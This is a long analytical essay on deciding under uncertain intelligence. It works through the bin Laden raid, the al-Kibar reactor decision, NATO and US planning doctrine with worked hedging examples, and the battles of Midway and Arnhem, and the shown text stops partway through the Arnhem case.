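In autumn 2010 intelligence officials told President Barack Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had followed a man they suspected of having once carried bin Laden's messages. In a phone call, the man had said he was "with the same people as before". The evidence also fitted other occupants, such as a different terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

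Obama first asked for other ways to find out who lived there. Some produced useful information, but none identified the occupants. By spring 2011 the agencies had run out of feasible methods, and each week of delay made it more likely that the people inside would notice the surveillance or leave for some other reason. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's view, responsiveness was the only major element of uncertainty that changed between autumn and spring, and this change was decisive.

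Officials never agreed on the probability that they had found bin Laden. At a meeting in March, after dozens of reviews, Obama heard estimates ranging from 30 or 40% to 95%, the highest from the leader of the CIA's bin Laden team. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%, and most people said about 80%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

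Morell told Obama that the disagreement came from differences in experience, not information. The counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after a run of successes, while Morell had worked on the mistaken estimates about Iraq's weapons. Since everyone had seen the same evidence, it made sense to average the estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser average 40, 60, 80 and 95% to get 69%. They would discount the lowest figure, which came from a team under orders to be sceptical, and perhaps the highest, whose author had led the search. Obama's 50% was well below the average. He may have been leaning towards caution, or he may have defaulted to fifty-fifty, as people often do when a question is confusing.

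Compared with doing nothing, a raid with a 50% chance of having the right house makes sense only if the harm from raiding the wrong house is no greater than the gain from raiding the right one. At 69%, the harm could be up to about 2.2 times the gain, and at 30%, up to 0.43 times. Anyone who put the harm below 0.43 times the gain should have supported the raid whichever estimate in the room was right. Spending half an hour on the consequences of raiding the wrong house might have been more useful than arguing further about the odds.

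Planners can work out the value of another month's collection in the same way. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe three forecasts that analysts might have given Obama in April, all starting from 70%. The table applies two sets of invented payoffs to these forecasts. The first set comes from the forest example and has a threshold of 33%. In the second, a mistake loses 150, so the threshold is 60%.

| What a month of collection might bring | Acceptable chance of losing the target, threshold 33% | Acceptable chance, threshold 60% |
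|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of ending at 60%, 70% or 80% | none | none |
| 75% chance of rising to 80%, 20% of falling to 50%, 5% of ruling him out | 4% | 33% |
| 35% chance of confirming he is there, 15% of ruling him out, 50% of no change | 12% | 47% |

Waiting is worth much more when the estimate is near the threshold for acting. If the threshold is 33% and the estimate is 70%, the case for acting is already so strong that even a good chance of a decisive answer justifies only a small risk of losing the target.

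American forces raided the compound in May 2011 and killed bin Laden there. His presence is weak evidence that the team leader, who estimated 95%, had judged better than Morell, who estimated 60%, because it was only 1.6 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. Obama's timing is easier to defend, since he waited while more collection might still have produced useful intelligence and acted once it could not.

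### The refusal to strike al-Kibar

Four years earlier, analysts had been surer about al-Kibar, a large building in Syria's eastern desert, with better evidence and less disagreement, but President George W. Bush had refused to attack. US agencies had been watching the building since 2005 and had called it "enigmatic". In April 2007 Israeli officials showed the US government dozens of photographs taken inside and outside it. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, then asked Bush to bomb it, as Zenko recounts in *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*.

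American officials later explained the evidence to reporters in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). The windows, doors and holes in the photographs matched those in satellite images, so the photographs were of this building. The vertical tubes for control rods and fuel inside were arranged much like those in North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. No power lines led out of the Syrian building, so it was not a power station, and it was poorly suited to research.

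Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, wanted to test the conclusion that the site was a reactor. According to Zenko, an outside analyst assigned to argue that it was a reactor agreed within days that it was. A second team, made up of senior CIA weapons analysts, had orders to prove that it was something else. They spent a week considering alternatives, including chemical weapons, missiles and a vanity project of President Bashar al-Assad's. The best alternative they could find was that the reactor was fake. Their failure is stronger evidence than the outside analyst's agreement, because they were trying to reach the opposite conclusion.

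Hayden gave Bush four judgements:

| Claim | Confidence before the strike |
|---|---|
| The building is a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea have cooperated on nuclear work for about ten years | High |
| North Korea helped to build this reactor | Medium |
| The reactor is part of a weapons programme | Low |

The last rating was low because the CIA had found no plant to separate plutonium from used fuel and no work on a bomb. It did not mean that the analysts doubted the claim. One official at the briefing said "we believe it", and another explained that the rating showed how much evidence lay behind each statement, not whether analysts were "more or less sure". Hayden recalls saying of the weapons programme, "Of course it is." The claim could have high probability with low confidence because the certainty came mostly from general knowledge of why a state would build such a reactor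 in secret.

The rating still served as advice against a strike. Jeffrey Lewis's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) quotes the journalist Bob Woodward, who reported that Hayden later told others he had shaped the presentation to discourage a strike. Bush told Olmert that he could not justify an attack "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (April 2008) said there was "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. The government accused Syria on evidence it had thought too weak for bombing, which is consistent if bombing requires more proof than an accusation does.

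#### Reasons other than doubt

If Bush thought the claim very probably true, doubt alone cannot explain his refusal. At 95%, the simple formula would favour a strike unless a mistaken one did at least 19 times as much harm as a correct one did good. But even a correct strike would have caused much of that harm. Bush wrote in his memoir, as Ynet reports, that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would bring "severe blowback". American analysts warned that a strike could start a war, according to Ynet's interview with Hayden, and Syria had missiles with chemical warheads that could reach all of Israel.

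Such harm has the same effect as the lost support in the forest example. If the harm from blowback is 60 whether or not the assessment is right, the threshold in that example rises from 33% to 73%. If the harm is 100, no probability is high enough to justify acting, so better intelligence would not help. Zenko thinks the risk to American interests from another pre-emptive attack on a Muslim country was Bush's main concern.

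Bush also had alternatives. The CIA thought sabotage was unlikely to work, so he chose to publicise the evidence and press Syria, through the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to dismantle the reactor.

#### How long Bush could wait

Friedman and Zeckhauser defend the delay, arguing that waiting would do little harm because the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material and the agencies could still collect more intelligence. The officials at the 2008 briefing described a much shorter deadline. By early August 2007 they could see nothing left to build, and they thought the reactor could start at any time, although weeks or months of testing were likely.

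The United States had years to prevent a Syrian weapon, because a reactor has to run for some time and its fuel must then be processed before there is any plutonium for a bomb. But it had perhaps only weeks to bomb the reactor before start-up, after which an attack could have spread radioactive material. Lewis argues that the time to strike was before start-up, and that Bush's choice could have led to a working reactor if Israel had not intervened.

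Lewis also could not see why the failure to find the plant reassured anyone. Syria might have hidden it well. Suppose the analysts were 90% sure of a weapons programme, and had only a 20% chance of finding the plant if there was one. Finding nothing should then have lowered their estimate to about 88%. The missing plant justified rating the evidence as incomplete, but not thinking the programme much less likely.

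It also matters which claim the decision depended on. The CIA specialists who had worked on the case issued a commemorative coin with the words "No core/No war". Lewis reads these as two aims, to keep the reactor from running and to avoid a wider war. The first aim depended only on the building being a reactor, and Hayden had high confidence that it was.

#### Israel's strike

Olmert had the same photographs but a different balance of gains and losses. Israel regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence, which makes B very large and the threshold low. Bush's adviser Elliott Abrams says in The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused* that when Bush refused, Olmert replied that Israel would act. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on September 6, 2007. American officials say that Israel neither asked for approval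 nor received it.

The feared war did not follow. Washington kept quiet for seven months so that Assad would feel less pressure to retaliate, and Israel did not formally acknowledge the strike until 2018, as Ben-David (2026) notes in *Secret Syrian nuclear reactor on brink of creating atomic bomb materials*. The warnings may still have been reasonable, since Assad might have found an announced American attack harder to ignore.

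#### What inspectors found later

In October 2007 Syria blew up the ruins, briefly exposing the heavy concrete structures that analysts had expected to find inside, and then buried them. It insisted that the site had been a conventional military base. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, according to Reuters' *IAEA finds uranium traces in Syria* (2025), but the agency could not settle the question while Assad was in power.

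Assad's government fell in late 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. In September 2026 the IAEA confirmed that the site had been a reactor under construction. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) describes about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a connected site, 55 of them in fuel rods, and a fuel plant inside Syria. In 2007 the CIA had not identified any way for Syria to make the fuel. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) adds that one related location was for "planned reprocessing activities" (separating plutonium). If Syria had only planned that work, the CIA may have been right that there was no finished reprocessing plant.

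These discoveries make a weapons programme more likely, because they supply or explain two of the missing pieces. They do not include a bomb design or a team working on one. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor was very efficient at producing material for weapons, but also that "intentions cannot be judged" (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

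Bush's refusal is therefore easier to defend as a judgement about blowback than as a response to low confidence. The proof he asked for was unlikely to arrive before the reactor could start. After 19 years and a change of government, inspectors had found the fuel but still could not say what Assad had meant to do with it.

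## Planning so that wrong intelligence is survivable

Bush and Olmert faced a yes-or-no question about one building. A commander defending a border has more options, because there are several ways to position the troops. Suppose the neighbour is massing troops, and analysts judge, with low confidence, that there is a 70% chance its main attack will come in the north and a 30% chance it will come in the south. The commander has too few troops to be strong in both places. Sending them all north would rely entirely on the analysts being right. The alternative is a hedge, which gives up some advantage if the intelligence is right but limits the damage if it is wrong.

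### The planning steps

American staffs work mainly from two manuals. Joint Publication 5-0 (JP 5-0), *Joint Planning*, covers operations that combine several services. The Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* cites an edition dated July 1, 2025. The Army's FM 5-0, whose latest edition dates from November 2024, sets out the military decision-making process, which the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) describes as the primary planning process for division staffs. NATO's equivalent is *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which came out in June. Britain uses the NATO text and will add national elements later, according to the government's notice for *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations (AJP-5)* (2026).

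These processes all have seven steps and differ mostly in what the steps are called. A "course of action" is a plan that either side might follow.

| Step | What the staff does | Where doubtful intelligence matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | Studies the orders from above and works out how much time it has | Less time means less collection |
| 2. Mission analysis | Works out what the force must achieve, and lists facts, assumptions and gaps | A weak judgement can slip in as a fact |
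| 3. Developing courses of action | Estimates the enemy's options, then drafts its own | The staff chooses which enemy options to plan against |
| 4. Analysing them | Wargames each draft against those options | A draft may work only if one forecast is right |
| 5. Comparing them | Scores the drafts against the commander's criteria | The criteria may not reward a plan that survives a surprise |
| 6. Decision | Presents a recommendation to the commander, who chooses | The commander accepts or refuses the remaining risk |
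| 7. Writing the plan or order | Turns the choice into instructions | Troops can use an alternative only if someone has written it down |

When headquarters plan one after another, NATO wants each to use no more than a third of the available time, so that the units below can prepare. If 72 hours are available, the top headquarters has 24 hours to reach a decision and the next one down has 16. Better intelligence that arrives on the second day comes too late for the top headquarters' decision.

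Commanders can depart from the manuals. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe US joint doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgement as paramount. NATO lets a commander tell the staff to develop a single course of action when the situation is urgent. That plan ought to be able to survive a wrong forecast, because the staff will have no other ready. The Army paper reports that division staffs struggle to fill their planning cells, and a short-handed staff will probably be tempted to skip developing alternatives.

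### Testing the assumptions

A planning assumption is an unproven claim that planners treat as true so that they can continue planning. Marshall (2011), in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*, quotes the joint manual, which contrasts assumptions with facts. A fact is information "known to be true", such as a verified enemy position. A low-confidence assessment never meets that standard, but a busy officer can accidentally present it as a fact by copying "the main attack will probably come in the north" into the plan without the word "probably".

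The joint manual also requires an assumption to be "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue", as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*. NATO's test is almost the same, but uses "necessary" instead of "essential".

The assumption that the main attack will come in the north is logical and realistic, since the north is the likelier place, but it isn't necessary. The staff can prepare for both attacks instead, so they should take it off the list of assumptions. By contrast, they may be unable to plan the second week of the defence without assuming that an allied brigade will arrive by day ten.

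NATO also forbids assumptions that remove the hardest part of the problem, such as an enemy capability, or that credit friendly forces with unrealistic successes. For example, a staff that has no troops for the south may not assume that nobody will attack there. Each assumption may create a risk, and if one turns out to be false, the staff must plan an alternative. NATO recommends sending a small reconnaissance team to the area early, partly to check the key assumptions.

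A useful entry in the list might read: "We assume that the central bridge can carry tanks, based on a survey in March. If it can't, the reserve needs nine more hours. The engineers will check by Thursday." This takes a minute longer to write than "bridge is usable", but the next shift will know what to do if the engineers find that the bridge can't carry tanks.

### The enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses

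Before drafting their own plans, NATO staffs assess the full range of what an adversary might do and pick out the most likely and most dangerous courses of action. Ideally, they then wargame each draft plan against both. NATO warns that the results of a wargame are only data points about risks and opportunities, and that they neither validate nor invalidate a plan.

An enemy's most likely option can still be unlikely, because it only has to be likelier than each of the others. If an enemy has four options with probabilities of 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%, a staff that plans only for the most likely one will have planned for the wrong option about two times in three.

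In the border example, a northern attack is the most likely course at 70%, and a southern attack is the most dangerous if the commander has left the south empty. Suppose that with all the troops in the north, a northern attack would cause 10 units of loss and a southern attack would cause 100. The plan's expected loss is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37, and the less likely southern attack accounts for 30 of that, or about four-fifths.

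Planners who consider two enemy courses of action can still miss a third. The neighbour might attack in both places, or feint in the north to draw the defenders away. NATO has its intelligence staff refine their estimate as planning goes on, which gives them a chance to add such options.

### Capabilities or intentions

Deciding which courses belong on the list raises an old argument about whether to plan for what an enemy can do or what it intends to do. Raymond favored capabilities in December 2026: "Attend more to capabilities than any theory of intentions."

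For the commander, this means asking, for example, whether the southern roads can carry a tank division and its fuel. If they can't, the commander can rule out the south and defend the north without holding back a reserve, whatever the neighbour's leader wants.

Manheim objects that investigators who start from capability may provoke a suspect into looking guilty. This objection applies when motive is in doubt. He thinks intelligence officers can often take motive for granted, because the foreign officials they study want to advance their own country's interests. But governments can make the same mistake with a neighbour that has a strong army and no wish for war. If they mobilise in response to that army, the neighbour's leader may expect an attack and decide to strike first.

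Planning against capabilities alone covers too many threats. Almost every neighbour with an army could attack somewhere, and a state that prepared for all of them would need a reserve on every border. Planners have to leave some threats out, and to choose which, they have to judge intentions. Capabilities can also be hard to establish, as the mistaken prewar assessments of Iraq's weapons showed.

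NATO has its planners assess both intentions and capabilities, listing each actor's motives and goals and its forces' strengths and weaknesses. This seems right, because the most dangerous course depends mainly on capabilities, and planners can't identify the most likely one without considering intentions. Capabilities are the better guide to what forces a country will need in five years, because an army takes years to build. But a leader can change their mind overnight, so the choice of which units go on alert tonight has to depend partly on signs of intent. Raymond's rule is a good way to decide which attacks are possible, but planners can't use it to estimate the 70% and the 30%.

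### From gaps to decision points

The staff's next job is to turn what it doesn't know into questions for collectors. "Are the bridging units on the northern or the southern road?" is a better question than "Where will the neighbour attack?", which is too broad to direct a satellite. The bridging units matter because a main attack across a river needs bridges, while a feint can do without them. The staff is looking for evidence with a high likelihood ratio, meaning evidence that is much more likely if one explanation is true than if the other is.

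NATO calls the most important of these questions priority intelligence requirements. It pairs them with questions about the commander's own forces and links both to a decision point, an event in time or space where the commander expects to have to make a decision. In NATO's example, a force has a main supply base and an alternate one. The commander should move supplies to the alternate base if the threat of ground attack has degraded the main base for more than two weeks, the alternate base is ready and guarded, and the commander has the authority to move there. The staff also works out the earliest and latest times the commander can decide.

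Suppose the commander splits most of the troops between north and south and keeps a reserve in the centre. Each garrison can hold alone for 24 hours. The reserve needs 4 hours to receive its orders and 12 to move, so the commander can wait until 8 hours after the attack begins to decide where to send it. If a drone picture takes 3 hours to reach the headquarters, the last one that can inform this decision is taken at hour 5.

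This moves the commander's problem from what Treverton calls a mystery to something closer to a puzzle, because the commander no longer needs a forecast of where the attack will come, only a way to recognise it during its first five hours.

NATO's table for linking questions to decisions calls for "confirmed" indications, but a planner with thin evidence may have none by hour 8. The plan should therefore specify what the commander will do if the intelligence is still unclear. Here the default would be to send the reserve north, because the northern attack is more than twice as likely.

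### Branches, reserves and a worked example

A branch is a prepared alternative within a plan, for use if a stated condition occurs. NATO says that branches answer "what if?", while "sequels", which are options for the next phase, answer "what's next?". Sending the reserve south if the bridging units appear there is a branch. Having this branch in the plan may reassure the staff, but it will work only if fuel is in place along the southern road, the drivers have been briefed and it has been agreed who gives the order.

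The commander now has three plans to compare. The losses below are invented, and those for the reserve plan assume the reserve goes to the right place. A plan's "regret" is its loss minus the lowest loss any of the three plans would have had against the same attack.

| Plan | Loss if attack is north | Loss if attack is south | Expected loss at 70% north | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forces north | 10 | 100 | 37 | 90 |
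| All forces south | 100 | 10 | 73 | 90 |
| Split force with central reserve | 30 | 35 | 31.5 | 25 |

The expected loss for the reserve plan is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 35 = 31.5, the lowest of the three. To see how far this depends on the 70%, let p be the probability of a northern attack. The expected losses are then

all north: 100 − 90p
all south: 10 + 90p
reserve: 35 − 5p

The reserve plan is best when p is between about 26% and 76%. It equals the all-south plan at the lower end of that range, where 95p = 25, and the all-north plan at the upper end, where 85p = 65.

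So the analysts could be wrong about the probability by more than 40 points in one direction without affecting the choice. In the other direction, an error of more than six points would change which plan is better, but a mistake there does little harm. The reserve plan is worse than the all-north plan by 3 if the true probability is 80%, and better by 14 if it is 60%. A commander who can't tell whether the figure should be 60% or 80% should keep the reserve.

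The reserve plan also protects against overconfident advice. When advisers are 90% confident, sending everything north looks much better, with an expected loss of 19 against 30.5 for the reserve plan. But if they are as overconfident as Friedman's officials, whose 90% judgements were true 57% of the time, the expected loss is about 49 for sending everything north and about 32 for the reserve plan.

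The reserve plan is never the best plan in hindsight. Whether the attack comes in the north or the south, critics can point out that all the troops should have been there. This exposes the commander to outcome bias, even if the decision was sound.

The reserve plan also has the lower maximum regret, 25 against 90. Maximum regret can be calculated without probabilities, which is useful when analysts cannot agree on any, but ignoring probabilities can lead to a bad choice when they do agree. At a 99% chance of a northern attack, the reserve plan has an expected loss of about 30 and the all-north plan about 11, yet the reserve plan still has the lower maximum regret. A planner with even a rough estimate of the probabilities should use expected loss and treat maximum regret as a check on how bad a mistake could be.

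### Assumption-based planning

The reserve plan no longer depends on a forecast of the enemy's choice, but it still rests on other assumptions. James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a book from the US research organisation RAND, describes a method for finding them. RAND traces many unwelcome surprises to an assumption that leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

Dewar's method has five steps. Planners first list the plan's assumptions, including those that nobody has written down. They then look for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. According to a summary of the method on the blog The Lateral Lens, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, an assumption is load-bearing if the plan would change significantly were the assumption false. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could break it. Mind Tools, a management training site, gives a specific date as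 an example of an assumption that could be very vulnerable. The assumption that the allied brigade will arrive on day ten would be one of these.

For each assumption that is both, the planners define signposts, which are warning signs that it may be failing. They also choose shaping actions, which make it less likely to fail, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Applied to the reserve plan, the results might look like this:

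| Assumption | What could break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reserve can cross the central bridge | A missile strike or a flood | Missile units move within range, or the river rises | Post air defences at the bridge | Keep a floating bridge ready upstream |
| The neighbour can attack in strength in only one place | A large call-up of reservists | A second set of bridging units appears | Mine the southern approaches | Hold back a third of the reserve |
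| Each garrison can hold for 24 hours | Heavier artillery than expected | Ammunition trains arrive near the border | Dig deeper shelters | Prepare a second line further back |

Two of these three assumptions concern the commander's own bridge and troops. Engineers can inspect the bridge tomorrow, but the commander can only guess at the neighbour's decision. Much of the reserve plan's benefit comes from replacing that guess with several assumptions that the commander can check and partly control.

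The method does not show which plan is best. Dewar writes that its purpose is to confront uncertainties honestly and that it is not driven by the likelihood of success. It also depends on the imagination of the people using it, who may not list an assumption they all share. An outsider can help by asking why each unit is where it is.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, also developed at RAND, goes further by testing a plan against many possible cases. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes it as combining assumption-based planning with decision analysis, scenarios and computer modelling. It is meant for what RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* calls deep uncertainty, in which the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how likely future events are or how actions lead to results. Analysts start with a proposed plan and look for the conditions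 under which it fails, rather than starting with a forecast and looking for the best plan.

A real study may run a model thousands of times, but twelve cases are enough to show the idea. Suppose the attack can come in the north or the south, and can be as strong as expected or half as strong again, which multiplies all losses by 1.5. The reserve may also arrive late, which adds 10 or 20 to the losses before that multiplication. The commander decides that any loss up to 60 is tolerable. The reserve plan then performs as follows:

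| Attack | Reserve on time | Delay adds 10 | Delay adds 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, expected strength | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| South, expected strength | 35 | 45 | 55 |
| North, stronger | 45 | 60 | **75** |
| South, stronger | 52.5 | **67.5** | **82.5** |

The reserve plan is tolerable in nine of the twelve cases. The all-north plan is tolerable in six, because it fails whenever the attack comes in the south, with losses of 100 or 150. All three failures of the reserve plan combine a stronger attack with a late reserve, so the plan is tolerable whenever the reserve arrives on time. The commander should therefore assign the next spare company of engineers to the road rather than argue for another week about whether the chance of a northern attack is 60% or 80%.

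*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to planning a mix of munitions. It recommends the method partly as a way to find adaptive strategies, which change as events unfold. A reserve with a decision point is a small example. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) makes a similar case for climate policy and argues that searching for better predictions can be counterproductive.

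The rule "tolerable in as many cases as possible" is disputed. *Tough enough* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines it philosophically under the name "robust satisficing". One difficulty is that the plan it favors can depend on where the planner sets the limit of tolerable loss. If the commander will tolerate a loss of only 50, the reserve plan is tolerable in six cases, the same number as the all-north plan.

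Another difficulty is that counting cases implicitly treats them as equally likely. The attack comes in the south in half of the twelve cases, although the analysts give a southern attack only a 30% chance. The method is most convincing as a way to find weaknesses, but planners still have to judge how likely the bad cases are before committing resources to prevent them.

### What hedging costs

If the analysts are right about the north, which has a probability of 70%, the reserve plan loses 30 where the all-north plan would have lost 10, a difference of 20. If they are wrong, which has a probability of 30%, the reserve plan saves 65. On average, the reserve plan adds 14 to losses and saves 19.5, for a net saving of 5.5. Practical problems could erase a margin this small.

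Dispersed troops are weaker than the same number kept together. In a simple model by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, in which every soldier can fire at every opponent, a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its size. Two equal forces of 1,000 would destroy each other. But if one of them is split into halves that fight one after the other, the side that stayed together wins both battles and still has about 700 soldiers. Real battles are messier, and trenches and hills help defenders, but the model explains why commanders dislike spreading out. NATO lists both concentration and flexibility among its principles of operations, and leaves the trade-off between them to the commander.

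Delay is another disadvantage. While the commander waits until hour 8 for a clearer picture, the garrison under attack fights alone, and the enemy can use the time as well. NATO similarly notes that if the enemy also rests and resupplies, pausing an operation to do so brings no net gain and may even leave the force worse off.

A commander can also send the reserve to the wrong place, for example in response to a feint. Suppose this happens with probability e and results in a loss of 70. The plan's expected loss then rises to 31.5 + 38.5e. When e is more than one in seven, this exceeds the expected loss of 37 from sending everything north from the start. Keeping a reserve therefore makes sense only if the commander expects to recognise the real attack at least six times out of seven. An opponent who knows about the reserve has a good reason to attempt deception.

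Once the commander has used the reserve, a second attack would meet tired garrisons with nothing behind them, so the plan should specify which units will form the next reserve and when. Waiting wears out troops too. Crews on alert for a month sleep badly and wear down their engines, and reservists are missing from their jobs. If the warning lasts for weeks, the commander may have to rotate units through the reserve, which means keeping more troops out of the line than originally planned.

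Stronger evidence can also justify giving up most of the hedge. If new reports raised the chance of a northern attack to a well-founded 95%, the expected loss would be about 30 under the reserve plan and about 15 under the all-north plan. The commander should then move most of the reserve north and perhaps leave a few patrols on the southern road.

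## Four military decisions made on uncertain warning

The commander on the border had a probability of 70%, whereas real commanders usually have incomplete decrypts, reports from strangers and colleagues who disagree. The results of the four decisions below range from a famous victory to the destruction of a division, but because of outcome bias, results alone are a poor guide to who decided well.

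### Midway, 1942

In the spring of 1942 the Japanese navy planned to seize Midway, a small American base northwest of Hawaii, and to destroy the US aircraft carriers when they came to defend it. American codebreakers could read part of the Japanese navy's main code. The U.S. Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History* quotes a message from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, saying that his side intercepted about 60% of the possible messages and decoded about 40% of those, or roughly one message in four. Nimitz had no other source. On May 27 the Japanese changed their cipher and almost every later message became unreadable, so he would have to rely largely on messages at least a week old during the battle.

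The messages called the target "AF". In March, analysts at Corregidor, in the Philippines, had identified AF as Midway. Their colleagues in Melbourne and Hawaii agreed, partly because the Japanese used codes beginning with A for American places. But some naval analysts in Washington thought AF was a radio designator and not a place, while others suggested Samoa, the US West Coast or Hawaii.

Someone in Hawaii, by some accounts the chief codebreaker Joseph Rochefort, thought of a trick to settle whether AF was Midway. Midway was ordered by undersea cable to complain over the radio, in plain English, that it was short of fresh water. On May 22 codebreakers in Melbourne translated a Japanese intelligence message reporting that AF had only enough water for two weeks. This evidence has a very high likelihood ratio, because the Japanese might well send such a message if AF was Midway but almost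 certainly would not if AF was Samoa.

The Department of Defense's history reproduces the Japanese message but says there is no direct evidence that anyone staged the shortage. In Station HYPO's *How Codebreakers Helped Secure U.S. Victory in the Battle of Midway* (2025), the historian Craig Symonds says that Rochefort already knew where AF was and wanted to convince Washington.

Washington initially doubted that Midway was the target. On May 15 a message that probably came from Admiral Richmond Turner, the navy's chief war planner, predicted that the Japanese force would head for northeast Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji. In Hawaii, General Delos Emmons, the army commander, urged Nimitz to plan against Japanese capabilities instead of intentions, and to expect land-based aircraft to attack Oahu. Nimitz responded by assigning Captain James Steele to argue against the Midway estimate at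 every opportunity, but Steele never found enough evidence to change the decision.

Accounts differ on whether Nimitz's superior, Admiral Ernest King, was among the doubters. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the two men agreed almost completely about Japanese intentions by May 16. But Steeljaw Scribe's *Countdown to Midway* quotes the memoir of Edwin Layton, Nimitz's intelligence officer, who thought Nimitz had staked the fleet on his own judgement against that of King and his staff. Both could be right, because King could accept the target and still dislike the risk. Nimitz's report on the battle, published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, records that King correctly suspected a trap and ordered him not to risk the carriers and cruisers unduly.

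Nimitz could hold his carriers back and probably lose Midway, from which Japanese bombers could threaten Hawaii, or he could send them against a navy that had about ten carriers to his three. Allied strategy also favored caution because the United States was supposed to defeat Germany first and, as Navy Times puts it, avoid "decisive action" against the main Japanese fleet. According to *What WAS Nimitz Thinking?* (Parshall, 2022), Nimitz was still willing to fight as many as five carriers with two if the damaged *Yorktown* could not be repaired in time. Losing his carriers would have been a disaster, but perhaps not a permanent one, because the United States had 11 more under construction when the war began.

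He also limited the damage a mistake could do. He instructed the two admirals at sea, Frank Jack Fletcher and Raymond Spruance, to follow "the principle of calculated risk". 19FortyFive quotes its definition, "the avoidance of exposure of your force to attack by superior enemy forces", unless they had a good prospect of doing the enemy greater damage. The admirals, who could see the enemy, could therefore decline to fight if they judged that they lacked that prospect against a superior force.

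The carriers waited northeast of Midway while long-range aircraft from the island searched for the Japanese. This gave Nimitz a decision point, because his admirals could find out whether the enemy had come before revealing their own ships. Another ship was stationed at French Frigate Shoals, an atoll where the Japanese had planned to refuel flying boats that would scout Pearl Harbor. Nimitz sent a small force without carriers to cover the Aleutian Islands, where codebreakers expected a second attack.

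The intelligence was very good but incomplete. Layton had forecast that the carriers would attack from the northwest on the morning of June 4, on a bearing of 325 degrees, and that scouts could sight them about 175 miles out at around seven. Just after six that morning, a scout reported planes on a bearing of 320 degrees at 150 miles. But nobody had detected Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's battleships, which were following hundreds of miles behind the carriers. Analysts in Melbourne had even concluded that he would not take direct command in any particular area. The calculated-risk instruction protected the fleet against this error too. On the night of June 4, Spruance withdrew eastward instead of chasing the beaten carriers towards ships he did not know were there.

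American aircraft sank all four Japanese carriers. The United States lost the *Yorktown*, a destroyer, about 145 aircraft and 307 people. The battle was closer than these figures suggest. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 006* (2017) reports that 77 of the 152 carrier aircraft in the first strike were flying in directions that would have missed the Japanese carriers. A group of 33 dive-bombers found the carriers through both chance and its leader's good judgement, and happened to arrive at the same time as 17 from the *Yorktown*.

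Historians disagree about how much credit intelligence deserves for the American victory at Midway. Wirtz (2025), in *The Battle of Midway*, gives some of the credit to the commanders who understood the estimates and acted on them. Wirtz (2026), in *Was the Battle of Midway Won or Lost?*, puts more weight on Japanese mistakes, such as bringing four carriers when six might have been possible, and enduring repeated air attacks until the seventh succeeded. The Naval History and Heritage Command rejects the popular picture of a desperate gamble. Where the fighting happened, the Americans had 360 aircraft, including those on the island, against Japan's 248.

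Naval War College analysts later reasoned as Emmons had, criticising Yamamoto for planning around his enemy's intentions rather than its capabilities. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Midway's Strategic Lessons* (2013) points out that Nimitz also planned around intentions and benefited enormously. Unlike Yamamoto, who was guessing, Nimitz had evidence of what his enemy intended.

### Arnhem, 1944

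By September 1944 the German army was retreating quickly from France. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, the British commander of 21st Army Group, wanted airborne troops to seize a series of Dutch bridges so that tanks could cross the Rhine at Arnhem and drive into Germany. On September 4 he had approval for a version of the plan that used one British division. In *Arnhem*, a study from the RAF's historical branch, Ritchie (2024) traces the warnings that arrived afterwards.

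On September 5, British codebreakers read an order sending the 9th and 10th SS armoured divisions to rest and refit in an area that included Arnhem. A decrypt the next day placed their headquarters and the 9th near the town. Dutch resistance groups then reported SS troops moving into schools and barracks there, and by September 14 they had identified the 9th at specific places just northeast of Arnhem. At least two independent types of source, intercepted messages and people on the ground, therefore placed the 9th near Arnhem.

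Montgomery's intelligence staff, under Brigadier Edgar Williams, had reasons for discounting the warning that two SS divisions were at Arnhem. The divisions had certainly been ordered there, but they might not have carried out the order in such a chaotic retreat, and no later decrypt confirmed that they had. The staff considered the Dutch reports possible but not certain. They also knew that both divisions had lost most of their tanks in Normandy, and therefore thought the divisions were too weak to matter even if they were at Arnhem.

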